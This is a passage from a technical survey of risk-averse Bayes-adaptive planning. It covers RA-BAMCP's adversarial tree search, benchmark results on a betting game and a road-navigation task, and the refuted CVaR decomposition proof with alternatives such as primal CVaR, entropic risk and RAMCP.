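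The agent also uses y as the CVaR level for the rest of the run. After the bad result, the run is certain to be among the worst fifth, so the agent maximises the average return over all continuations. After a good result, only an especially bad continuation could still put the run in the worst fifth, so the agent becomes more cautious.

The adversary needs only one set of factors per step because T⁺ already averages over the posterior. A higher probability of a slow crossing could mean a worse road or worse luck, and the game does not distinguish between them. A slow crossing also both delays the agent and suggests that later crossings will be slow.

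Rigter and colleagues' Proposition 2 states that the best CVaR in the BAMDP equals the value of this game under optimal play. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) later refuted this equivalence in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. The experimental results below do not depend on the proposition, because they are returns measured in simulated runs.

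### Searching the game tree

Like the BAMDP itself, the game is too large to solve exactly except in very small problems, and the adversary adds a continuous range of choices at each step. The algorithm, Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RA-BAMCP), approximates the solution by extending the tree search of the risk-neutral planner BAMCP.

The tree has three kinds of node. The agent picks an action at an agent node, the adversary picks a set of factors at an adversary node, and a random draw determines the next state at a chance node. Every node stores the number of visits N and an estimate Q of the return from that point on. Each simulation starts at the agent's current state and moves down the tree:

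- At an agent node, it follows the action with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / N′), where Q and N′ are the estimate and visit count for that action. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried.
- At an adversary node, it follows the set of factors with the lowest value of Q − c√(log N / N′).
- At a new chance node, it computes the posterior for the history so far, which gives the transition probabilities for the next draw.

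When the simulation leaves the tree built so far, each player follows a simple default policy until the run ends. The simulation then updates the averages at every node it visited. Rigter and colleagues set c to 2 and ran 100,000 simulations before the first action and 25,000 before each later one. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, observes what happens and searches again from there.

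The algorithm has to limit the adversary's continuous range of choices, which it does through progressive widening. It gives each adversary node one random set of factors and adds another each time N^0.2 reaches the number of sets already available, where N is the number of visits to the node. A node with 100,000 visits has only about ten sets.

Because RA-BAMCP works with so few sets, it chooses them using Bayesian optimisation, which is separate from the agent's belief about its environment. It fits a Gaussian process to the sets it has already tried and their estimated returns. This statistical model predicts the return of each untried set and gives a standard deviation for the prediction. RA-BAMCP adds the set for which the predicted return minus two standard deviations is lowest, so it favours sets that seem harmful to the agent or whose predicted returns are very uncertain.

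Proposition 3 states that, if the weight on the standard deviation is chosen appropriately, this procedure will with high probability eventually add a set of factors close to the adversary's best choice. In the proof, that weight grows as the search adds options, but the experiments kept it at 2. The proof also relies on a theorem about a particular class of functions. It argues that functions in this class can approximate the game's value function as closely as desired, but this does not imply that the value function itself belongs to the class, as the proof then assumes.

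BAMCP is faster because it uses root sampling, which keeps each simulation in a single sampled MDP and so avoids computing a posterior inside the tree. RA-BAMCP cannot use root sampling because it needs the averaged transition probabilities at every node to check which factors the adversary may use.

### The betting game

Rigter and colleagues tested the planners on two small problems. They ran each planner for 2,000 episodes and drew a new environment from the prior for every episode, so the returns varied with both the environment and chance events within it. They measured the mean return over all episodes, over the worst 20%, and over the worst 3%, which is only 60 episodes.

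In the first problem, the agent starts with 10 units of money and plays six rounds. In each round it can bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 units, if it has enough money. It then wins or loses the amount it bet. The return is the money left at the end.

The agent does not know its probability of winning. Its prior is a Beta distribution, the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet, with counts of 10/11 for wins and 1/11 for losses, which gives an average probability of winning of 10/11. The prior has only as much weight as one observed round because its counts add up to 1.

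| Planner | Worst 3% | Worst 20% | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP (risk-neutral) | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 |
| RA-BAMCP, α = 0.2 | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| RA-BAMCP, α = 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The risk-neutral planner does very well on average. An agent that bets 10 units every time has a probability of about 0.8 of winning all six rounds and finishing with 70. But it has a 1 in 11 chance of losing all its money in the first round, so the worst 3% of outcomes are all zero.

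At α = 0.2, caution lowers expected return by about 12.5 points and raises the average over the worst fifth by 3 points, or about two standard errors. The average over the worst 3% is still zero. An agent that optimises the worst fifth may accept ruin in a small part of it if the rest of that fifth improves enough.

At α = 0.03, the agent almost never bets. A short calculation shows why, assuming that the agent learns nothing from rounds when it does not bet. The table shows the calculation for an agent that loses every bet.

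| Losses so far | Probability that the next bet loses | Probability of the whole losing streak, including that bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 6/11 ≈ 0.545 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 23/33 ≈ 0.697 | 0.035 |

The CVaR at level 0.03 is at most the average return over any set of outcomes with a total probability of at least 3%. If the agent plans to stop after one loss, it finishes with at most 9 units in 9.1% of runs. If it plans to stop after two, it finishes with at most 8 units in 5% of runs. If it plans to make a third bet after two losses, then in 3.5% of all runs it loses that bet too and has at most 7 units.

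After three losses, the agent cannot expect to recover the money. It has at most three rounds left, and its estimated probability of winning is 0.23. Even two wins in a row would raise the estimate to only 0.48, so every remaining bet loses money on average. Any plan that involves a bet therefore has a CVaR below 10, while never betting guarantees 10.

This result depends on the agent accounting for future changes in its belief. If the probability of winning were fixed at 10/11, three straight losses would have a probability of 0.00075, 46 times lower than the figure in the table. Rigter and colleagues also tested a planner that ignores these changes and computes the CVaR in a single MDP obtained by averaging over the prior. With α set to 0.03, it still bet, and its average return over the worst 3% of episodes was 0.00. They attribute this failure to the planner underestimating the probability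 of repeated losses.

### The car-navigation problem

In the second problem, a car must navigate a road network with four types of road. Each section of road can be fast, medium or slow. The prior counts for these three outcomes are 1, 1 and 0.4 for every type of road, so a section is slow with probability 1/6. The car loses one point per unit of time and gains 80 points when it arrives. The planners look up to ten steps ahead.

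| Road type | Fast | Medium | Slow | Expected time under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1 | 2 | 18 | 4.25 |
| Main road | 2 | 4 | 13 | 4.67 |
| Street | 4 | 5 | 11 | 5.58 |
| Lane | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.17 |

Highways are the fastest on average but have the worst delays, while lanes are slow and predictable. The car learns as it drives, because all roads of the same type share one unknown distribution. After one slow section of highway, the probability that the next will be slow rises from 0.17 to 0.41, and the expected time for a highway section rises to 8.3, longer than for a lane. A car that starts on highways may therefore switch to other roads early, but only after the first delay.

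| Planner | Worst 3% | Worst 20% | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP (risk-neutral) | 5.56 | 21.46 | 50.16 |
| RA-BAMCP, α = 0.2 | 18.91 | 27.76 | 38.33 |
| RA-BAMCP, α = 0.03 | 23.51 | 25.41 | 29.56 |

If the car always arrives, its journey time is 80 minus the return. The most cautious planner then increases the average journey time from about 30 to 50 and reduces the average over the worst 3% of journeys from about 74 to 56. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a very late arrival does. It probably isn't for a taxi company, if late arrivals just annoy some customers. It would make more sense for an ambulance carrying a patient who can survive a journey of 60 but not one of 70.

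Moderate caution works much better here than in the betting game. At α = 0.2, the planner achieves about three quarters of the improvement in the worst 3% of outcomes with 57% of the loss in expected return. The car can choose roads of intermediate risk. In the betting game, the RA-BAMCP agent could reduce its bets, but at α = 0.2 it still went broke so often that the worst 3% of outcomes were all zero.

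Risk aversion may reduce expected return slightly more than the table shows, because BAMCP, the risk-neutral planner used for comparison, is only approximate. BAMCP was a reasonable reference, since Guez and colleagues had found that it performed best on all the problems they tested. But in an additional test by Rigter and colleagues, a risk-averse policy-gradient method with α = 0.2 and a different learning rate reached an expected return of 51.78. This is about three standard errors above BAMCP's 50.16, so BAMCP had not found the policy with the highest mean.

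### Comparison with other planners

Rigter and colleagues adapted existing CVaR methods as baselines. Value iteration, a form of dynamic programming, solves the game on a grid of values for y and was feasible only for the betting game. The policy-gradient method simulates many runs and repeatedly adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that improves its CVaR. The table compares RA-BAMCP with the best baseline set to the same α, and each score is the CVaR at that α.

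| Problem and level | RA-BAMCP | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Betting game, α = 0.2 | 20.09 | 20.77 (value iteration) |
| Betting game, α = 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 (value iteration) |
| Navigation, α = 0.2 | 27.76 | 24.70 (policy gradient) |
| Navigation, α = 0.03 | 23.51 | 23.92 (policy gradient) |

RA-BAMCP has the best score in only one of the four comparisons. It is within sampling error of value iteration in both betting tests and slightly behind the policy gradient in navigation at α = 0.03. The abstract's claim that it "significantly outperforms baseline approaches" is therefore too strong if it refers to every comparison. RA-BAMCP's advantage is that it performs consistently, whereas the policy gradient does well in navigation at α = 0.03 but scores only 2.90 in the betting game at the same level. Rigter and colleagues attribute the policy gradient's uneven results to local optima,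 where no small change to the policy improves the score.

RA-BAMCP also needs less computation for a single episode. In the betting game at α = 0.2, it takes 79 seconds per episode, compared with about 8,600 seconds for value iteration. But value iteration runs once and its policy can be reused, while RA-BAMCP has to search again in every episode, so value iteration takes less total computation after about 110 episodes. In navigation at α = 0.03, the policy gradient takes about ten hours to train and RA-BAMCP takes 256 seconds per episode, so the break-even point is about 146 episodes. Tree search makes the most sense when the agent will face a particular problem only a few times.

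Rigter and colleagues also tested choosing the adversary's new factors at random instead of by Bayesian optimisation, with twice as many simulations to keep the computation time comparable. In navigation at α = 0.03, the average over the worst 3% fell from 23.51 to 16.06, while the expected return rose from 29.56 to 36.92. The random search had found a weaker adversary, so the agent underestimated its risks and drove too boldly. At α = 0.2, random choice was also worse, but by less than a point in navigation and by 1.7 points in the betting game, where the difference was close to the sampling error. These results support Bayesian optimisation mainly for very cautious agents.

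### Simple priors and small problems

The agent's prior is correct by construction in these experiments, because every test environment comes from the same distribution that the agent uses for planning. The results show that RA-BAMCP can limit bad outcomes across a population of environments that the designer has described accurately, but they provide no evidence about a car whose prior makes slow highways too rare. Even with a correct prior, the protection applies to the average over the worst runs and does not rule out any particular bad event.

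In his thesis, Rigter lists having to specify a prior as one of two main limitations. He doubts that an uninformative prior would be very meaningful for optimising risk, since the prior determines what counts as the worst few per cent of outcomes. The tests used only simple Dirichlet and Beta priors. More complex priors would be a problem for RA-BAMCP because it has to compute a posterior throughout the search tree.

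The other limitation is that Rigter found the method difficult to scale beyond these toy problems. A step with more possible next states gives the adversary more factors to choose, and its best choice depends on how it will use the rest of its budget. If the search fails to find the adversary's best play, it does not correctly optimise CVaR. Such errors can be dangerous because they make the agent less cautious than its α implies, as in the test with random factors.

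Rigter suggests two ways to handle larger problems. The first keeps the static objective and uses neural networks for both the policy and the belief update. The second switches to nested risk, which removes the need to track the adversary's budget but makes the result harder to interpret, especially in a BAMDP.

More recently, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used tree search for the nested option in *Beyond Expected Values*. They store an approximate distribution of returns for each action in the tree, instead of just an average, and compute the CVaR directly from it, so the search does not need an adversary with continuous choices. They prove a bound on the error in the starting state's estimated value that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n simulations, apart from errors due to approximating the distributions. However, the guarantee applies to nested CVaR in an MDP that the planner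 can simulate, with no prior over environments.

*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) modifies two existing tree-search planners to optimise nested CVaR in problems where the agent cannot observe the full state and plans with a belief about it. A BAMDP is a special case of such a problem, in which the unknown environment is the hidden part of the state, so this approach is closer to what a Bayes-adaptive agent needs. Its objective still differs from that of RA-BAMCP, which optimises static CVaR.

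## The error in the optimality proof and ways around it

RA-BAMCP plans through a game against an adversary, and its claim to optimality depends on Proposition 2, which states that the value of the game equals the best achievable CVaR. Rigter and colleagues adapted this equivalence from ordinary MDPs, where *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) had claimed it. Many later algorithms relied on it before Hau and colleagues found a counterexample. The error makes plans look safer than they are, which is a problem for a method meant to limit harm.

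### Why the level of caution has to change during a run

Because static CVaR is time-inconsistent, an agent that keeps applying the same α to the rest of the run can abandon its best plan. Suppose the driver choosing between routes A and B can wait for the traffic report, which is equally likely to announce light or heavy traffic. In light traffic, A gains 1 minute and B gains 2. In heavy traffic, B loses 1 minute, while A is equally likely to lose 2 or gain 2. At α = 0.5, the best plan is to take B in light traffic and A in heavy traffic. This plan gains 2 minutes in three quarters of cases and loses 2 in the rest, so the worst half averages 0.

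If a driver compares the routes again at α = 0.5 after the traffic report, they take B in both kinds of traffic, and the CVaR of the whole journey falls from 0 to −1. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) says that this inconsistency is why CVaR-optimal policies are hard to compute.

The driver would keep to the plan if α rose to 1 after a report of heavy traffic, since the averages there are 0 for A and −1 for B. Chow and colleagues' method works along these lines. It adds to the state a running risk level y, which Rigter and colleagues later used to track the adversary's budget. For a fixed policy, Chow and colleagues took the rule for updating y from Pflug and Pichler:

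CVaR(y) from s = R(s, a) + min over ξ of Σ ξ(s′) · T(s, a, s′) · [CVaR(y·ξ(s′)) from s′]

The factors ξ(s′) obey the same limits as in RA-BAMCP's game.

Chow and colleagues then turned this rule for evaluating a policy into a rule for finding the best one, by letting the agent choose the best action at every step:

V(s, y) = max over a of [R(s, a) + min over ξ of Σ ξ(s′) · T(s, a, s′) · V(s′, y·ξ(s′))]

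Since y lies between 0 and 1, a computer can cover its range with a grid and interpolate between the grid points. Chow and colleagues used the method to plan paths on a map with thousands of states. They also claimed that one calculation gives the best policy for every starting state and every α.

### The exchange that fails

Hau and colleagues' counterexample involves only one decision. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2, each with probability 0.5. In state 2 it receives 10 whatever it does. In state 1 it can pass, for a reward of 0, or gamble, which pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The risk level is α = 0.5.

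If the agent passes, the worst half of outcomes is the half that starts in state 1, and the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the loss of 50, with probability 0.2, and the return of 10 from state 2, with probability 0.3. The CVaR is then (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. Choosing at random between passing and gambling does not help, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

In the game, the adversary can change the probability of state 1 from 0.5 to any p between 0 and 1. The running level in state 1 then equals p. The table gives the value of the game for several choices of p.

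| Adversary's choice of p | Gamble | Pass | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

To find the true CVaR of an action, the adversary picks the lowest entry in that action's column, which is −14 for gambling and 0 for passing. The agent takes the higher of these, 0. The recursion for V works in the opposite order. It takes the better action in each row, and the adversary then picks the lowest entry in the last column, which is 4. Chow and colleagues assumed that the two orders give the same result, but in general only an inequality holds:

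max over π of min over ξ ≤ min over ξ of max over π

The last column is too favourable because the agent's action there depends on p. In a real run there is no adversary and no p to observe. The planner computes the running level from the factors it estimates to be worst. RA-BAMCP, for example, outputs its estimate of the adversary's best factors with each recommended action.

Which runs belong to the worst half depends on what the agent does next. The mistake is easy to miss because the running level has a plausible interpretation. If the agent plans to pass, every run that starts in state 1 is in the worst half, so y = 1 and it seems right to maximise the average from there on. Gambling has an average of 40, so the agent should apparently gamble. But if it does, the runs that start in state 1 no longer make up the worst half, and the CVaR of the whole run drops to −14.

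In this example the reported value is wrong, but the planner may still choose to pass, because both actions are worth 0 in state 1 at a running level of 0.6. Hau and colleagues therefore constructed a second example, with three actions in state 1, where the planner also chooses a worse action. At α = 0.5, it reports a CVaR of 100 and selects an action with a true CVaR of 0, although another action has a CVaR of 50. Other rewards can make the loss arbitrarily large, and such examples exist for every α strictly between 0 and 1. A finer grid for y does not help, because the recursion converges to a unique solution that can be higher than any policy's CVaR.

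### What falls and what stands

Hau and colleagues list Rigter and colleagues among those whose optimality claims they refute, and note that the extension to Bayesian MDPs was given without proof. The counterexample also applies to BAMDPs, because an ordinary MDP is a BAMDP whose prior puts all its weight on one transition function. Rigter and colleagues define a BAMDP with a fixed starting state, so the example needs an extra first step whose only action leads to state 1 or state 2.

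The same numbers also give a counterexample to Proposition 2 when the agent has epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two environments are equally likely, and the first step leads to state 1 in one and to state 2 in the other. The histories and their probabilities are unchanged, so the game still has a value of 4 and the best CVaR is still 0.

The decomposition is correct for a fixed policy, and Hau and colleagues give a new proof of this. They suspect that researchers overlooked the problem because the decomposition works for evaluation and fails only in optimisation. Rigter and colleagues' Proposition 1, on how the adversary divides its budget between the prior and the transitions, also concerns a fixed policy, so the counterexample does not affect it. Nested CVaR is also unaffected, because it is defined by a step-by-step recursion.

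RA-BAMCP's simulated scores are also still valid. However, Rigter and colleagues called its performance in the betting game near-optimal after comparing it with value iteration, which uses the same faulty recursion. At α = 0.2, some other policy might do better than both. At α = 0.03, never betting is optimal because any bet brings the CVaR below 10, which can be shown without the recursion.

A running risk level gives the right answer for the quantile, even in optimisation. Hau and colleagues show that the quantile of the whole return is a maximum over the ways of dividing the risk level among the next states, whereas CVaR is a minimum. The agent's choice of action is also a maximum, and two maxima can always be taken in either order. A designer who accepts that the quantile does not measure the size of the worst losses can therefore use this method, with some technical corrections that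 Hau and colleagues made to an earlier version.

### An error that overstates safety

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain why the recursion fails and prove that the computed value is never below the true CVaR for any policy that uses the running risk level. A designer who requires a CVaR of at least 2 would approve the plan in the counterexample, because its computed value is 4, although its true CVaR is at most 0.

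The policy that gives the value of 4 passes if y is at most 0.6 and gambles if y is higher. In the game, the adversary chooses p = 0.6, so y is 0.6 and the agent passes. The true CVaR of passing is 0, and the adversary would have to raise p to 1 to bring the game down to that value. But then y would also be 1, and the policy would gamble, which yields 40 on average. The adversary therefore avoids p = 1, even though the agent never gambles in a real run.

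Godbout and Durand turn this into a general test. They take the multipliers for complete runs that define the true CVaR and look for running levels that could produce them step by step. These levels must end at the right totals, keep the probabilities at each step summing to 1, and lead the policy to the actions it actually takes. The computed value is exact if and only if all three conditions can hold at once. Policies that ignore y meet the last condition automatically, which is why evaluation works for them.

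The designer can therefore check a planned policy by writing it as a function of the history alone, then simulating it or evaluating it with the rule for a fixed policy. This shows the policy's true CVaR, but not whether a better policy exists.

Godbout and Durand also show that using one policy for every α, which Chow and colleagues presented as a major advantage, is impossible in some MDPs. In Hau and colleagues' example with three actions, the best action in state 1 is different for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but all three starting levels lead to a running level of 0.5 there. A policy that depends only on the state and the running level therefore can't choose the best action for all three. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level. They leave open whether, for a single α, every policy has an equivalent that uses the running level and has no evaluation error.

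### Choosing a threshold first

A different formula for CVaR, its primal form, avoids the adversary altogether:

CVaR(α) = max over z of { z − E[(z − G)⁺]/α }

Here G is the return and (z − G)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below a threshold z, or zero if it does not. Hau and colleagues attribute planning methods based on this form to Bäuerle and Ott (2011) and several others, and state that their counterexample does not affect these methods. The planner now maximises over both z and the policy, and the order of two maxima does not matter:

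max over π of CVaR(α) = max over z of { z − (1/α) · min over π of E[(z − G)⁺] }

For each z, the planner computes the policy with the smallest average shortfall. This is a standard expected-utility problem with a payoff of −(z − G)⁺ at the end of the run. The best action depends on how much reward the agent has already collected, so the state of an ordinary MDP must also include the accumulated reward. In the counterexample, every z from 0 to 10 gives the correct value of 0.

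A driver who keeps the threshold z fixed also follows the plan. The best plan has z = 2, and in heavy traffic the average shortfall is 2 on route A and 3 on route B, so the driver still takes route A after the report.

In a BAMDP, the primal form needs no additional state. The state (s, h) already contains the full history, and the reward function R(s, a) is known, so adding up the rewards along h gives the accumulated reward. This follows from the definitions and is not a theorem of Bäuerle and Ott. For each z, the problem is therefore a BAMDP with a terminal payoff that depends on the final history, and its best policy is Bayes-optimal for that payoff. A planner that replaces the history with counts to save memory may have to store the accumulated reward separately, but not in the betting game, where the agent's money is already part of the state.

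In the five-step example with the safe action, unknown action and probe, probing first returns 39 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At z = 39, the average shortfall is 0.1 × 40 = 4, so at α = 0.11 the formula gives 39 − 4/0.11 ≈ 2.6. Averaging the worst 11% of outcomes directly gives the same value. The table also lists the thresholds at which the other plans are best.

| Threshold z | Plan with the smallest average shortfall | Average shortfall | Value at α = 0.11 | Value at α = 0.5 |
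|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 39 | Probe first | 4 | 2.6 | 31 |
| 50 | Try the unknown action | 6 | −4.5 | 38 |

The shortfalls do not depend on α, which enters only in the last step, so a planner that has solved the problem for all thresholds z can read off the best plan for any α. Godbout and Durand describe the primal approach as limited to one risk level at a time, but this holds only in the sense that the agent must settle on one z before it starts.

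A search over z can get stuck at a local peak. At α = 0.11, each row of the table is such a peak, and between z = 0 and z = 39 the value falls to about −0.9 before it rises again. A search that starts at 0 and moves only uphill would stop there, and the agent would stay safe. The planner therefore has to try thresholds across the whole range of possible returns, which has no natural bound. With finely graded rewards, the accumulated reward can also take a huge number of values. Researchers have considered the primal approach inefficient for these reasons, and Godbout and Durand still see a practical advantage in the running risk level, which always stays between 0 and 1.

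For Bayes-adaptive planning, the primal form may still be preferable despite this drawback, because fixing z removes the adversary. The risk-neutral planner BAMCP could then in principle solve the problem for each z with root sampling, which RA-BAMCP cannot use, and root sampling would let it handle more complex priors. BAMCP would have to repeat the search for many values of z, and only experiments could show whether the total computation stays manageable.

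### Entropic risk

Planners can also give up CVaR for a measure that suits dynamic programming. The entropic risk measure with parameter β is

Ent(β) = (1/β) · log E[e^(βG)]

Negative values of β make the agent cautious. The measure approaches the average return as β goes to zero and the worst possible return as β becomes very negative.

The exponential of a sum is a product, so e^(βG) splits into one factor for the rewards already collected and another for the rewards still to come. The first factor is the same for every action that the agent can take now, so it does not affect the choice. The planner can work backwards from the end without a running risk level or an accumulated reward:

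V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + (1/β) · log Σ T(s, a, s′) · e^(βV(s′)) ]

Static and nested CVaR differ for the two coin flips, but entropic risk at β = −1 is −0.87 whether the planner applies it once to the sum or step by step. A BAMDP is an MDP with state (s, h) and transition function T⁺, so the recursion also applies there.

Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, use entropic risk as a stepping stone to measures that people find easier to understand. They start from an inequality called Chernoff's bound, which limits the probability of a return below a target by means of the same exponential average. For CVaR at level α, the corresponding approximation is the entropic value at risk (EVaR):

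EVaR(α) = sup over β < 0 of { Ent(β) − log(α)/β }

EVaR is never higher than CVaR, so its errors are on the cautious side, unlike those of the running risk level. (Hau and colleagues found that a published recursion for EVaR with a running risk level fails even for a fixed policy, so the planner should go through the entropic measure.)

This caution can be excessive. For probing in the five-step example, CVaR at α = 0.11 is 2.6, but EVaR is about −0.5. An agent that maximises EVaR therefore stays safe at this level and begins to probe only when α exceeds about 0.119, compared with 0.103 for CVaR. A return with only two possible values is an unfavourable case for the approximation, and Marthe and colleagues expect it to be tighter when rewards are varied and extreme outcomes are rare. Varied rewards also slow the primal method, so the two approaches complement each other.

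Marthe and colleagues improve on a grid of β values by computing every policy that is optimal for some β. They prove that there are finitely many such policies, and that each is optimal on a finite number of intervals. When β crosses from one interval to the next, typically only one action changes, in one state at one time step. The planner can then compare the policies on the measure the designer cares about.

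In the five-step example, trying the unknown action is optimal for β between 0 and about −0.048, probing is optimal between −0.048 and −2.30, and staying safe is optimal below that. Comparing the true CVaRs of these three plans at α = 0.11 selects probing, the correct choice that EVaR missed. The policy with the best CVaR is not guaranteed to be among the plans found by varying β, since it may have to depend on the accumulated reward, and an entropic policy never does.

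The drawback of entropic risk is that its parameter is hard to interpret. An α of 0.11 refers to the worst 11% of outcomes, but β = −0.048 has no comparable meaning. β also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten moves the boundary between trying and probing from −0.048 to −0.0048, but leaves every boundary in α unchanged. A designer who takes β from another task without rescaling it could make an agent ten times more or less cautious than intended.

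## Caution about the model alone

CVaR of the whole return treats a red light and an unfamiliar city as the same kind of risk, because a single α covers both. A taxi company may want to separate them. Over thousands of journeys, good and bad luck at the lights evens out, but if the company's model of the city is wrong, every journey suffers from the same mistake. Some objectives therefore average out chance within each environment and apply a risk measure only to the uncertainty about which environment is real:

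max over π of ρ( E[G(π) | T] )

E[G(π) | T] is the average return of policy π in an environment with transition function T. The risk measure ρ, such as CVaR, applies to the agent's belief about T.

Suppose a coin flip pays +100 or −100, and the agent knows that the coin is fair. The average is 0 in every environment the agent considers possible, so a model-only objective gives playing and declining the same value. CVaR of the whole return is −100 at α = 0.5 and negative at every α below 1, so declining scores higher. Suppose instead that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and the agent considers both equally likely. A single flip has the same payoff distribution as before, but the average is now +100 in one environment and −100 in the other, so a cautious agent declines under both objectives.

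A model-only objective therefore adds no caution about the mountain road, whose crash rate is well documented. Song and colleagues say their work differs from safe exploration because it does not address such hazards.

### Percentiles, worst cases and samples of models

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied an objective of this kind. The planner looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed level y, subject to

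P( E[G(π) | T] ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.1, the designer can say that, given the belief, the policy's average return is at least y with 90% probability. Here, y is the 0.1-quantile of the average returns across environments.

According to Song and colleagues, Delage and Mannor's results imply that optimising the percentile objective is NP-hard under general uncertainty about the transitions, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Exact optimisation remains difficult even with independent Dirichlet beliefs. In *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) add that the resulting policies are typically too conservative and that the objective does not account for mean performance. They use risk measures to balance the mean against the percentile. Optimising this balance is also NP-hard, but their two approximate algorithms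 produced much less conservative policies than existing approximations for the percentile objective.

A robust MDP plans for the worst model in a set instead of using a belief. *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) describes a drawback of this approach for agents that learn. Data that make a model less likely without ruling it out do not change the worst case. Suppose there are two possible environments, and a test lowers the probability of the bad one from 0.1 to 0.001. A robust planner that keeps both in its set will plan exactly as before. A planner that applies CVaR at α = 0.1 to the new belief will give the bad environment a probability of at most 0.01.

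Chen and Bowling's k-of-N measures (2012) approximate CVaR over models by sampling. Each measure draws N models from the belief, selects the k on which the policy does worst, and gives the agent one of these at random. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) explains that these measures can be optimised tractably and approach CVaR at level k/N as N grows. In the five-step example, the bad environment has a probability of 0.1, and CVaR at level 0.2 raises its weight to 0.5. The agent meets it with a probability of 0.41 under the 1-of-5 measure, 0.46 under 2-of-10 and almost exactly 0.5 under 20-of-100. With few samples, the measure is somewhat less cautious than CVaR.

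### An adaptive planner for a finite set of models

Sharma and colleagues combine CVaR over models with Bayes-adaptive planning. Their motivating example is a doctor treating a new patient whose physiology affects how a treatment works. The doctor cannot observe this physiology directly and has to learn about it during treatment. Sharma and colleagues' planner, Robust Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RAMCP), starts with a finite list of M possible models and a prior probability for each. Its policies depend on the history, so the agent can change treatment after seeing how the patient responds.

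They chose to be cautious only about the model because they consider the belief about which model is true the weak point. Only one model is true, so almost any belief is wrong to some degree, but they assume the chance events within each model are well understood.

As in RA-BAMCP, the agent plays against an adversary, but this adversary moves only once, before the run, when it changes the probabilities of the models, multiplying none of them by more than 1/α. It cannot change the transitions, so the game does not need to track a risk level during the run and avoids the recursion that Hau and colleagues refuted. If the agent may choose its policy at random, the order of maximum and minimum does not matter, by the standard minimax theorem, because the expected return is linear in both the adversary's probabilities and the agent's.

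An agent can sometimes achieve a higher value by choosing its actions at random. Suppose two models are equally likely and α = 0.5. Action A returns 10 in the first model and 0 in the second, and action B does the opposite. Either action alone has a value of 0, because the adversary can make the unfavourable model certain. Choosing A or B with equal probability raises the value to 5, because the average return is then 5 in both models. Under CVaR of the whole return at the same level, the random choice is still worth 0, because half of all runs return 0.

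RAMCP finds such a mixture by repeating four steps:

1. It simulates runs in every model and adds the results to a single search tree, with each model weighted by the adversary's latest probabilities.
2. It uses the tree to estimate the agent's best actions against the average of the adversary's choices so far.
3. It updates the agent's average return in each model.
4. It solves a linear programme to find the most harmful probabilities that the adversary may choose.

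The final policy picks each action with a probability proportional to how often it was best during the search. This averaging is necessary because the adversary's best choice can keep switching between models. One version, RAMCP-F, recalculates the whole tree in every round, and Sharma and colleagues prove that it converges to an optimal policy. RAMCP-I is faster because it updates the tree incrementally. It has no such guarantee, but both versions gave similar results in a small test.

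That test was a bandit with two pulls per run and two possible models, whose prior probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4. Two of the four arms reveal the true model. One gives a low reward in both models, while the other gives a higher reward on average but varies greatly between them. The remaining two arms are noisier, and each has the highest average reward in one of the models. As α fell, the average reward under the prior decreased and the reward in the less favourable model increased. At α = 0.25, the adversary can make either model certain, so the agent is already planning for the worst case. The adversary's choice switched rapidly at this level, but its running average settled.

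The larger test simulates a patient whose health ranges from 0 (death) to 19 and starts at 3. Each of 15 randomly generated response profiles specifies how three treatments are likely to change the patient's health. The prior gives the first profile a probability of 0.25 and each of the others 0.0536. At α = 0.2, the adversary can raise the probability of one of these rarer profiles to at most 0.27, whereas a robust MDP would give the worst profile a probability of 1.

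The risk-neutral plan performed best on average when the profiles followed the prior, but its performance could fall quickly when the distribution of profiles shifted. The plan with α = 0.2 was much less sensitive to such shifts but performed worse on average under the prior. Sharma and colleagues consider α = 0.6 an attractive compromise because it improved robustness with a small loss in average performance. They also tested an exponential transformation of the reward, a common way to add caution, and found that it lowered the expected reward under every distribution they tried.

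These results concern errors in the probabilities of the 15 profiles and give no evidence about patients whose response is missing from the list. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) makes the related criticism that RAMCP assumes a specific parametric form for the uncertainty about transitions. RAMCP's search also requires a lot of computation, because it simulates every possible sequence of actions. Three treatments over four steps give 81 sequences per profile, and each additional step triples the number.

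### The Bayesian risk MDP

The Bayesian risk MDP (BR-MDP) makes planning easier by applying the risk measure at every step. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, and Song and colleagues study a version with an infinite horizon, in which a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. For known rewards, the Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · ρ[ Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ] }

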